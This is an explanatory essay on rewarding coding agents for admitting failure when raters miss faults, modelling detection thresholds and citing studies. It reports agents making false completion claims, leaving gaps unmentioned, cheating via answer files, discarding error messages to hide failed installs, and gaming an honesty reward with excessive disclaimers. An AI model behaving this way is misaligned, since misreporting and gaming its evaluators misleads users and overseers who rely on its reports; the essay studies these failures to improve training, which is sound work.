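# Rewarding AI systems for admitting failure when raters cannot tell that the work failed

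## What is a candid failure report, and how do raters reward it?

Developers train large language models partly on human judgment. Raters, the people a developer pays or asks to judge a model's outputs, compare several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to answer in the preferred way. The developer writes a rater guideline that explains what raters should look for.

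A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run commands. It finishes a job by writing a short report on what it did, and the person who asked for the job often reads little else. A candid failure report is a model's true statement that its own work failed or is incomplete. A false completion claim is a model's statement that its failed or unfinished work succeeded. This second definition doesn't depend on intent, so an agent that overlooks a fault and reports success makes a false completion claim, just as one that hides the fault does.

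For example, a developer asks a coding agent to repair a function that averages the prices in an order file, because the function breaks whenever a price is missing. After the agent's change, the function handles missing prices but crashes when the file is empty, and the developer needs it to work on any order file. The project's tests all pass because none of them uses an empty file. The agent can end its report with "fixed, all tests pass" or with "my fix still fails on empty input". The first report's claim about the tests is true, so a rater who reruns them will see nothing wrong.

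Real agents make this kind of mistake. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, the agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete", but its code stopped before adding the indexes whenever a table already had a composite key (a key made of several columns). Yang and colleagues call this overstated condition handling, and it accounts for 71 of the 339 claims they classified. All 339 come from cases where a user objected and the agent then conceded, so the share describes the mix of known errors, not how often agents make them.

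### From a rater's choice to the agent's behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how ratings shaped the behaviour of InstructGPT, an early family of OpenAI models. The models were first trained on answers that people had written. About 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt. Each pair of outputs in a ranking is a preference comparison, which records that a rater liked one output better than the other. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

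The comparisons then train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Write r(x, a) for the score of the preferred output a on prompt x, and r(x, b) for the score of the rejected output b. Training lowers the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a rater will prefer one output to the other. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer "fixed, all tests pass" to "my fix still fails on empty input". The loss is lowest when the false claim scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

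In the last step, the model being trained writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original version. The reward model stands in for the raters, and it tends to reward outputs with the kinds of flaws they tended to miss.

The formula includes the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the rater's reason for choosing. A rater who picked "fixed" after an hour of testing therefore leaves the same record as one who picked it because it sounded finished. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but agreement doesn't show that raters are right, since two raters who both forget the empty file will also agree.

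Developers also take rewards from automated tests and AI judges, which can have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator who credits claims of success rewards the report rather than the work. They cite SALMON, an earlier project whose assistant began adding remarks that its own answers were helpful or perfect, until its developers added a principle against self-assessment. They also cite contrary evidence from tests of an AI judge, in which fixed persuasive text that ignored the task won less than 1% of comparisons. So claims alone rarely persuade a decent judge, but the agent in the running example also delivers code that mostly works.

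### Four combinations of work and report

The work can succeed or fail, and the report can claim success or admit failure.

| Work | Report | What it is | What a rater learns by reading the report | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Claims success | True completion claim | Nothing that separates it from a false one | A search for inputs that break the code |
| Failed | Claims success | False completion claim | Nothing that separates it from a true one | A search for inputs that break the code |
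| Failed | Admits failure | Candid failure report | That the work failed, and where | One run on the input the agent named |
| Succeeded | Admits failure | Mistaken admission | Nothing that separates it from a candid report | One run on the input the agent named |

A rater who only reads an agent's outputs can sort them by what the agent claims, but must check the work to sort them by what happened. Some claims take much more effort to check than others. If the agent reports that its code "still fails on empty input," any rater able to run the code can test that in a minute. "Fixed" is harder to check because it covers every input the developer cares about. A rater who tries ten of them without trouble has some evidence for the claim, but has not shown that an eleventh will work.

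Reading the code as well may not help much. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents to order. An AI judge graded the source code of 50 deliveries without running it, and the grades were compared with how the deliveries performed in use. When the weakest builder was left out, deliveries that scored zero in use had nearly the same average code grade as the others (44.2 versus 45.8). The judge was a model and the tasks were hard, so the numbers do not carry over to a human rater checking a small bug fix, but they suggest that checking the work requires running it.

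Mistaken admissions seem to be rare for now. Wang and colleagues compared agents' final reports with the records of what the agents had done. In 6 of 42 reports on building an agent from scratch, and in 3 of 19 on improving an existing one, the agent claimed a completion that the records contradicted. The records contradicted no report that admitted partial failure. These results overstate how reliable an admission is as evidence, because the agents built from scratch averaged only 11.2 points out of 100 on unseen cases, and when nearly all the work falls short, an admission is almost bound to be true.

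If a developer rewards admissions whether or not they are true, agents will make more of them, so mistaken admissions may not stay rare. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents had learned, among other things, to game an honesty reward with excessive disclaimers.

Suppose raters compare the two reports from the running example, which describe the same faulty code, under a guideline that favours an admitted failure over a false claim of success. A rater who tries an empty file on both sees both crash, so she knows which report is false and chooses the other. A rater who never tries the empty file sees one agent that finished the job and one that did not. He chooses "fixed" without disobeying the guideline, because as far as he knows neither report makes a false claim. Every rater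 sees the admission, but only those who find the failure behind a false claim can see that it is false. This puts the candid report at a disadvantage that a more strongly worded guideline does not remove. The number of raters who must find the failure before candour earns more reward can be calculated.

The side-by-side format gives the rater some help, because the candid agent has named an input worth trying and a careful rater can try it on the other agent's code too. This works when the two pieces of code share the fault. Often they will not, since two attempts to fix a bug can go wrong in different places, and then the rater sees only the failure that the candid agent reported.

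### What developers ask for in writing

InstructGPT's raters mostly judged text rather than work done on a computer. Ouyang and colleagues list twelve things that raters recorded about an output, including its overall quality on a scale of one to seven, whether it failed to follow the instruction, whether it made up facts and whether it gave harmful advice, but none is about a model admitting failure. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A rater who puts helpfulness first will prefer a report that the problem is fixed to a report that the work still fails, if the rater believes both.

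Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness rather than honesty because they had no way to determine what a model believes. Measuring honesty would require comparing those beliefs with what the model writes. Similarly, a rater reviewing a bug fix can find out whether the code works, but she usually can't tell what the agent believed about it.

More recent documents explicitly call for candour, though they address the model's conduct and not the rater's. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) as a formal framework for model behaviour. Under the *Model Spec*, if an instruction is beyond the assistant's capabilities, the assistant "should be explicit about this" and then attempt the rest, or decline if there is no way to proceed. This comes close to the running example but doesn't quite cover it, because the coding agent carried out its instruction,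 got part of it wrong, and now has to describe the result. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. In the summary, they include "being honest" under being broadly ethical.

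To use a principle like that in a preference comparison, someone has to turn it into a rule for choosing between two outputs, such as "prefer the honest report". For the order file, that rule means "prefer the report that matches what the code does on an empty file", so the rater has to know what the code does in that case.

### How often agents misreport their work

This matters because agents were still making false claims in 2026. Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample from SWE-chat and checked 435 work reports against the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). This measure covers more than false claims of completion. It also includes miscounted lists of files and confident diagnoses that the evidence does not support, even when the work itself is sound.

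In one conversation, a user reported errors about missing database tables, and the agent added some code and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code had been discarding every database command because each one began with a comment. The user discovered the failure by running the program, which a rater who sees only the report and the changed code may be unable to do.

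In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents admit to skipping part of a job. They gave twelve models five jobs that each involved reviewing a set of files small enough for the model to take in at once, and the prompts asked the agents to describe the scope of their review. They counted a file as read on the evidence of a single line unique to it. Even by this generous test, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The agent admitted the gap in only about one in five incomplete runs.

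The table of four combinations leaves out reports that don't mention the gap at all, which are common for some models. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 65.9% of its incomplete runs and made a false claim in 9.8%. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned but made a false claim in 59.0%. Both kinds of report look like finished work to a rater who has not counted the files. Smyth and colleagues measured whether the agent did the reading, not whether its conclusions were right, but the two are connected. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

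In CheatBench, Phan and colleagues give an agent an assignment that plainly calls for honest work, leave a clue that leads to the answer, and count how often the agent tries to get the answer that way. In one task, the agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the reference coordinates. Across ten categories of task, the overall rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In many of the tasks, an agent that reads the answer file and then openly admits it still counts as cheating, and Phan and colleagues don't report how many agents admitted it. The rates show how often agents game a task when honest work gets hard, which is when a candid failure report would be most useful, but they don't measure how often agents write one.

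## How reliably must raters catch failures before admitting one pays?

The coding agent in the running example has finished its repair, but the code still crashes on an empty order file. The agent can now decide only what to report. Suppose a rater scores each output on its own instead of comparing two. An admission of failure scores h. A false claim of completion scores s if the rater believes it and c if the rater catches it. The detection rate, d, is the share of failed outputs presented as successes that raters recognise as failed.

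A false claim gets past the rater with probability 1 − d, so on average it earns

(1 − d)s + dc = s − d(s − c).

The admission earns h however good the rater is at finding faults, because the agent has already pointed to the fault. Admitting failure therefore earns more when

d > (s − h)/(s − c).

The top of the fraction is the reward an agent gives up by admitting a failure that it could have passed off as a success. The bottom is the reward it stands to lose if a rater catches it hiding the failure. The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this, since reinforcement learning makes it more likely to give whichever report has earned more reward on average.

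If s = 1, h = 0.4 and c = 0, for example, the threshold is 0.6. The guideline favours honesty, because raters give 0.4 to an admission and nothing to a false claim they catch. But if they catch only half of the false claims, a false claim gets 0.5 on average, which is more than the 0.4 for an admission, so training still teaches the agent to make false claims.

### Changing the rewards

A developer can lower the threshold by telling raters to reward admissions of failure more, or to punish false claims more heavily when they catch them. The numbers below are again illustrative.

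| Undetected false claim (s) | Admission (h) | Caught false claim (c) | Detection rate needed | What a candid agent gains by succeeding (s − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | above 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | above 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −1 | above 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no rate is enough | 0.6 |

Raising h from 0.4 to 0.7 halves the threshold, and so does lowering c from 0 to −1. A guideline can therefore make up for some weakness in detection. In the bottom row, raters treat a false claim they catch no worse than an admission, so the agent risks nothing by claiming success. Even perfect detection would only make the rewards for the two reports equal.

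Raising h, the reward for admitting failure, weakens the agent's reason to do the work. An agent that always admits failure and succeeds with probability p receives an average reward of h + p(s − h), where s is the reward for success. If s is 1 and extra effort would raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, that effort adds 0.06 to the average reward when h is 0.4 and 0.03 when h is 0.7. When h equals s, the effort adds nothing, so the agent loses nothing by giving up at the first difficulty and admitting it.

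The less often raters catch false claims of success, the closer the reward for admitting failure (h) must be to the reward for success (s). Admitting failure earns more on average than a false claim only if s − h is smaller than d(s − c), where d is the chance that raters catch a false claim and c is the reward for a caught one. If raters catch 30% of false claims and a caught claim earns 0, an honest agent must gain less than 30% of the reward for success by turning a failure into a success. This weakens its incentive to do the work well. A separate reward for honest reporting, independent of the score for the work, would avoid this trade-off.

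Lowering c leaves s − h alone, so it looks like the better tool, but it puts good work at risk. Raters sometimes mark successful outputs as failed, and the share they get wrong in this way is the false alarm rate, f. A true claim of success earns s − f(s − c) on average, which falls as the penalty grows. If a mistaken admission also earns h, then an agent whose work succeeded does better to say so only when f is below (s − h)/(s − c). The rewards favour a true report of both success and failure when

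f < (s − h)/(s − c) < d.

With h at 0.4 and c at −1, the middle term is 0.3. If raters wrongly fail 35% of sound work, a true success claim earns 0.3 on average, so an agent with working code would do better by saying the code was broken and earning 0.4. In the running example, a rater could expose that lie by trying the empty file. Vague admissions are harder to refute, because an agent can attach "this may not cover every case" to any code. Phan and colleagues describe models gaming Anthropic's honesty reward with excessive disclaimers, which suggests that agents can discover this tactic.

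No choice of rewards satisfies the condition unless d is larger than f, meaning that raters are more likely to fail bad work than good work, and a guideline can't create that difference.

An agent may also be unsure whether its work failed. If it gives failure a probability u, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, admitting failure earns more reward when u × d exceeds (s − h)/(s − c). With that fraction at 0.3, the agent must be more than 50% sure that it failed if the detection rate is 0.6, and more than 75% sure if the rate is 0.4. So as detection gets worse, the agent loses the incentive to admit failures it is unsure of before it loses the incentive to admit those it is confident of. This is unfortunate because a developer would want to know that a fix is doubtful before relying on it.

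### Comparing two outputs

In a preference comparison, nobody sets h, s or c, because the rater only records which output is better. In the running example, both repairs are broken and only one agent's report admits it. If raters prefer that report exactly when they catch the failure behind the other one, it wins a share d of the comparisons.

The loss function that Ouyang and colleagues used to turn such shares into scores comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by the results of paired contests. It gives each contestant a strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

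P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The best-fitting gap in score is again the log odds, which for the admission comes to

ln(d/(1 − d)).

When raters catch 90% of failures (d = 0.9), the reward model scores the admission 2.20 higher than the false claim. This gap shrinks to 0.41 at d = 0.6 and to zero at d = 0.5. At d = 0.4 it is −0.41, so the false claim scores higher and training pushes the agent towards it. These figures are illustrative, and whether real raters catch more than half of the failures in code has to be measured.

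The threshold stays at one half however strict the guideline is about false claims, because the record shows only which report won. A developer could lower it by asking raters to note when they have proved a claim false and counting those comparisons twice. The best gap then becomes ln(2d/(1 − d)), and the threshold drops to one third. This is the comparison format's equivalent of lowering c, and it has the same drawback, because false alarms that raters mistake for proof also count twice.

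Majority voting strengthens whichever choice each rater is more likely to make, so adding raters can hurt the admission's chances. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently, each with a detection rate of 0.4, and the majority decides. The admission wins only if at least two of them find the fault, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. The gap widens from −0.41 to −0.61. With a detection rate of 0.6, the same vote raises the admission's share from 0.6 to 0.648.

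Raters can catch more failures if they share evidence before they vote. A rater who has found the empty-file crash can quickly show it to the other two, who would presumably change their minds. The admission then wins whenever at least one of the three finds the fault. If each rater has a 0.6 chance of missing it, the probability of that is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. Three raters who each miss most failures can therefore reach a sound verdict together, provided that the others accept a demonstrated crash as decisive.

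Using several raters helps only if they don't all overlook the same things. If they all miss the empty file for the same reason, three raters find it no more often than one. AI judges have this problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable automatic graders, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

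The assumption that the admission wins a share d also leaves out that a rater can try the input named in the admission on the other agent's code. Suppose raters find 40% of faults unaided, but always find the fault when both agents' code crashes on the named input. If half of the pairs share the fault, overall detection rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Detection exceeds one half whenever more than one pair in six shares the fault. A developer could encourage this check by telling raters to run every named input on both outputs, which takes little effort.

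Even with good raters, the reward model can still favor false claims if it can't tell working fixes from broken ones. In many real pairs, the report that says "fixed" is true, and the rater should choose the working code over the failed attempt. Suppose this is so in half of the pairs. Raters who catch 80% of false claims then choose the admission in only 40% of all pairs. The reward model learns a single score gap for both kinds of pair, so it scores the admission lower. To avoid this, the reward model must also learn to recognize the false claims that raters catch, which may be harder if the fault shows up only when someone runs the code.

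### When raters see only part of the work

So far d has been a single number, which doesn't explain why raters miss failures. One cause is partial observability, where a rater sees only part of what the model did or of its results. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training on such a rater's choices would reward.

Their rater sees some observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The rater then tends to prefer the output that has the higher expected value under that belief. If V(o) is the value the rater expects after seeing observations o, then

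P(rater prefers o to o′) = σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))),

where β measures how consistently the rater picks the output that seems better. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with believed value in the place of real value. Standard training assumes that the two are the same.

In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers is worth 1, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, which reflects how much people dislike the concealment. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, attempt CUDA with normal logging, or attempt it with a command that throws away error messages.

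If the attempt with discarded errors fails, the log contains nothing but the confirmation that the drivers work. An agent that stopped after the drivers leaves exactly the same log. The rater gives probability p_hide to the possibility that the agent tried and hid a failure, and so values the log at

1 − p_hide(5 + r).

A failure that the agent logs openly is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding it therefore looks better than showing it when

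p_hide < 5/(5 + r).

This is the same threshold as before, with s = 1, h = −4 and c = −4 − r, and with suspicion in place of detection. If r is 1, the agent gains by hiding errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If r is 5, the threshold is 50%. If r is 0, meaning the rater minds the failure but not the concealment, the agent gains by hiding errors at any level of suspicion short of certainty.

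But p_hide differs from d because a rater who raises it has learned nothing about any particular log, whereas a rater who tries the empty file learns something about that piece of code. The more suspicious rater marks down every silent log equally, including those of agents that had nothing to hide. This raises the detection rate and the false alarm rate together, but training depends on a difference between them.

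### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues use the gap between believed and real value to define two ways in which training can go wrong. The overestimation error of an outcome is the amount by which the rater values it too highly, or zero if the rater doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Both definitions compare an agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, with a reference policy:

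- Deceptive inflation occurs when the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification occurs when the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is worse in reality.

An agent that hides a failed installation is a case of deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser proving how much work went into the past week. The adviser is better informed, but this is a worse use of the hour because it leaves no time to plan the next week. Neither definition refers to the agent's intent, so both fit the use of "false completion claim" for failures the agent overlooked as well as those it concealed.

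Their Theorem 4.5 connects the definitions to training. It assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that training treats the rater as someone who sees everything, and finds the policy that looks best given unlimited comparisons. If this policy is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy is not among those that look best, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one.

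A policy's apparent quality equals its true quality plus its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The trained policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so it must have a higher average overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average underestimation error, which is overjustification.

The theorem limits the ways that training on partial observations can fail. It implies nothing if the policy that looks best is also the best. This limit explains why making raters more suspicious doesn't simply solve the problem. Suspicion reduces overestimation but increases underestimation, which gives the agent a reason to spend effort on showing raters that its work is good.

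Lang and colleagues tested this on small simulated tasks with a simulated rater whose beliefs they could set. Besides the CUDA task, they used one in which the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python library. A successful NumPy installation produces no message by default. The agent can turn on a long, detailed log to prove success, but the rater would rather not read it. The table shows the results of standard training with the penalty r set to 1.

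| Task | Chance that the installation works | Rater's belief on seeing no message | What the agent learned | What would have been best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 that the agent hid a failure | Attempt it and discard the errors | Attempt it with normal logging |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 that the agent hid a failure | Attempt it with normal logging | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 that it installed silently | Skip it | Install it with default logging |
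| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 that it installed silently | Install it with the long log | Install it with default logging |

The effect is clearest in the CUDA results. The agent hides its errors from the moderately suspicious rater. It hides nothing from the very suspicious one, but it attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten. The attempt is worth −2.5 on average, while stopping after the drivers would have been worth 1. The agent attempts it anyway because stopping leaves a silent log, which this rater assumes conceals a failure.

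A level of suspicion between these two would not have helped. When CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the agent does best to stop, but Lang and colleagues show that standard training doesn't produce that policy at any value of p_hide. An agent that attempts the installation and discards errors either succeeds visibly, which the rater rates highly, or leaves the same log as an agent that stopped. Discarding errors therefore always looks better than stopping, whatever the rater thinks of silent logs. When the chance of success is above one in three, standard training does produce the right behaviour if the rater's p_hide exceeds the threshold.

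They also tried giving the training process the rater's beliefs so that it could correct for them. The corrected training found the best policy in three of the four cases, though they attributed one of those to luck. In the case in the table's top row, it still produced an agent that discards errors. That rater's choices fit more than one account of what the rater wanted, including some under which hiding errors is fine.

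A rater who knew exactly how often this agent hides failures, and reasoned perfectly from that, would value its policy correctly on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The rater would also have to update that knowledge as training changes the agent. Their own model still idealizes raters in other ways, since it assumes they compute expected values over complete histories of what happened, which people don't do.

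Applying Lang and colleagues' results to candid failure reports extends them to a case they leave out, in which agents tell people how things went. They deliberately assume that observations depend only on the state of the computer. They mention, as a problem outside their analysis, an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it isn't.

Treating a report like a log seems reasonable, because both can shape a rater's belief in much the same way. If anything, a report gives the agent more room to mislead. The installation agent can delete an error message but can't forge a message that CUDA works, whereas an agent that writes its own summary can falsely type "fixed". A report can also help the rater detect a failure, as when an admission names the empty file and gives the rater a test to run. Their model includes neither false claims of success nor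 admissions like this.

### Random misses and misses that a model can learn

Two groups of raters with the same overall detection rate can teach an agent different behavior. Suppose half of an agent's failures are crashes on ordinary order files and half are crashes on empty ones. One group catches 70% of each kind. The other catches 95% of the ordinary crashes and 45% of the empty-file crashes, which also averages 70%. In preference comparisons, the first group rewards the agent for admitting every failure, while the second rewards it for admitting the ordinary crashes and claiming success when only an empty file causes a crash. An agent trained by the second group would look candid in most spot checks.

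*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction formally. It studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. In one example, an agent says whether code is correct and gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches a human engineer's best guess and 0 if it doesn't. Honesty may still be the agent's best policy if the engineer's mistakes are unpredictable noise, but if the agent can predict the mistakes, it may get more reward by matching them.

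Under their definition, an evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training and given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The repair agent, for example, has seen its code crash on the empty file. If engineers catch that crash 60% of the time, their most likely verdict is "broken", which is true, and their misses count as noise. If they catch it 45% of the time, their most likely verdict is "works", which is false, and the agent can learn to expect it. The threshold is again one half, but it applies to each kind of failure that the agent can recognise, not to the average over all of them.

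Under their Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. It becomes an "evaluation simulator", giving the answer the evaluator would believe. The proof takes one step, since an agent rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdict will match it even where the verdict is wrong. They also prove that training can still produce an evaluation simulator when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, if the evaluator would err in some situations outside it.

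Theorem 5.1 rests on strong assumptions. It assumes a robustly capable agent, meaning one that chooses the best policy under every possible change to its environment, which no real model does. It also assumes that the agent makes a single decision that can't affect anything its reward depends on, including the evaluator's opinion. A coding agent breaks this condition in two ways, because it wrote the code it is reporting on and because an admission that names the empty file changes what the engineer believes. The theorem also requires the agent and the developers to think in terms of the same variables. It is best read as describing what rewards favour in the limit, and experiments have to show how far real training goes in that direction.

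Experiments with automatic graders, whose marks of right or wrong serve directly as rewards, give some idea of how reliable raters must be. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues describe the quality of such a grader with Youden's J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For raters, J equals d − f.

When errors are random, a model improves if J is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. It learns nothing if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on writing code agree with this theory, except that missed failures do more damage than false alarms. At a J of 0.3, models scored 14.6 when the errors were mainly missed failures and 16.0 when they were mainly false alarms, compared with 20.8 when rewards were correct.

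Some models can learn well despite a lot of random grading error. In another experiment in the same survey, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems after training with a grader that reversed its marks on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training with correct marks. But a Llama model collapsed when the grader reversed its marks on 30%.

This offers little reassurance about candour, because the model in these experiments could earn more only by getting more answers right, and any positive J is enough to reward that. Raters with a detection rate of 0.4 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 have a J of 0.3, so they can teach an agent to write better code. But when the same raters compare two failed attempts, they favour the false claim of success over the admission of failure, so training could make the agent more skilled and less candid.

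Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of grader errors that follow a pattern. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can check these exactly, they could build errors into the grader and track both the reward and the true accuracy. With random errors, training mostly took longer but reached about the same accuracy. Systematic false alarms, in which the grader fails certain kinds of correct answers, also mostly caused delay. When the grader failed every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

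Systematic misses did more harm. When the grader accepted wrong answers that came close to the right one, the models learned to get close and then stopped improving. By about step 50 of 500 in training, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer they gave. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models' accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with a perfect grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models began writing Python-like code and making up its output.

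In the near-miss experiment, the grader's rules never changed, but its detection rate fell almost to nothing as the models moved towards errors it couldn't see. A detection rate measured before training therefore may not hold for the failures the model produces later. A low initial error rate doesn't guarantee good results either. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer, the initial error rate fell but the final results got worse.

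Models don't find every blind spot. In the same experiments, patterns that were rare at the start and tended to go with wrong answers faded during training, because the model had few chances to be rewarded for them. Frequent patterns were more dangerous. Claims of success are among the most frequent patterns in reports, which suggests that models can easily reach the blind spots behind them. This is an inference, because none of these models could admit failure and no human judged their answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a milder result from code, in which incomplete tests accepted wrong programs during training. This inflated the rewards but didn't reduce the models' accuracy on separate tests.

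Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader on one step in ten was mostly enough to restore learning where accuracy had levelled off, but where accuracy had collapsed, they needed it every second step. A developer could imitate this by having experts thoroughly test a fraction of the outputs, though the experiments give no reason to expect that this would stop a model from exploiting the usual raters' mistakes. In most of the runs, the models kept producing whatever fooled the faulty grader and learned to put correct sums alongside it.

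## How often do crowdworkers and experts miss failed code?

When raters compare a failed attempt that admits failure with one presented as a success, they prefer the admission most of the time only if they catch more than half of the failures presented as successes. A developer whose raters miss too many can look for more expert raters. "Expert" can mean having general programming skill, knowing a library or field, knowing the particular project, or having the time and means to run the code. In the table, the crash on an empty file comes from the running example, and the other faults are ones the same repair could have had.

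| What the rater has | A failure it can expose in the order-file repair | A failure it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| General programming skill | The code divides by the number of prices, which is zero when the file is empty | The library that reads the file turns a missing price into zero, so the average comes out too low |
| Knowledge of the library or field | The library turns a missing price into zero | The project's invoicing code expects an average in pence, and the repair returns pounds |
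| Knowledge of the project | The repair returns pounds where the invoicing code expects pence | A crash on a kind of file that nobody on the project has thought about |
| Time and the means to run the code | Whatever visibly goes wrong on the files the rater tries | Crashes on files the rater doesn't try, and wrong averages that look right |

A developer can give any rater, expert or not, the means to run code. If code crashes on an empty file, a beginner who happens to try one will find the crash, while a computer science professor who skims the code may miss it. But programming skill and knowledge of the project both make a rater more likely to think of trying an empty file.

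### Crowdworkers who say they can program

Researchers and companies use crowd platforms such as Prolific, Clickworker and Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pay large numbers of people for small online tasks. Researchers who needed programmers for their studies have tested how many of the people who say they can program actually can.

*Do you really code?* (2021) tested 52 Clickworkers who had listed programming as a skill, along with programmers whose ability the researchers had verified. Of the Clickworkers, 42% scored below the weakest verified programmer. One question asked for a fix to an array-bounds error, in which code reaches for an item beyond the end of a list. 67% of the Clickworkers got it wrong, as did 24% of the verified programmers. The empty-file crash is a similar mistake, since the code assumes that a list contains something when it doesn't.

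Other platforms gave similar results. The same paper reports that only 33 of 129 self-declared programmers recruited through the survey company Qualtrics could read simple pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) tested 206 people who said they could program in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Only 55 (27%) answered every question correctly, including one that required running some code. The test required more than basic programming ability, and some of those who failed may be competent in another language.

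Ebert, Serebrenik and colleagues (2022), in *On Recruiting Experienced GitHub Contributors for Interviews and Surveys on Prolific*, describe using Prolific's filter for people with software development knowledge. Most of the people who passed it had none, and the researchers gave up on the platform. The filter relies on what people say about themselves, and *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) points out that Prolific doesn't check it. People can get more paid work by claiming more skills, so they have a reason to exaggerate, as would raters paid by the task.

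None of these studies measured a detection rate, but a rough calculation shows how it depends on the mix of raters. Suppose that 27% of raters can program and catch 80% of failures, while the rest believe whatever the report claims because they can't judge the code. Overall, raters would then catch 0.27 × 0.8, or about 22%, of failures. To catch more than half, more than 62.5% of them would need to know how to program.

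Unskilled raters do less damage if they choose at random. In the same example, the admission would win about 58% of comparisons (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.5), because random choices favour neither report. The harm comes from raters who can't judge the code and take a confident report as evidence that it works. A developer could therefore reduce the harm just by letting raters answer "I can't tell" and leaving those comparisons out of training.

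Screening is the more obvious remedy, though it has to be strict. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) describes a study in which Mechanical Turk workers looked for the faulty part of a program. To qualify, they had to answer at least three of five questions correctly about what a piece of code would output. The test had four versions, and workers could take each one once. Someone with a 30% chance of passing each version would have a 76% chance of passing at least one, if the attempts were independent. A screen like this keeps out people who can't read code, but passing it is little evidence that someone would think to try an empty file.

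Raters' programming skill also depends on where they are recruited. *Lost at C* (2022), an experiment on writing code with AI assistance, cites a comparison by Tahaei and colleagues in which computer science students from a university mailing list had better programming skills than recruits from the crowd platforms tested, and cost the least. Researchers have had relatively good experiences with the freelancing site Upwork. Companies that train AI systems can recruit and test their raters much more carefully than an academic with a small budget, so the figures from open platforms shouldn't be read as estimates of how many professional raters can program.

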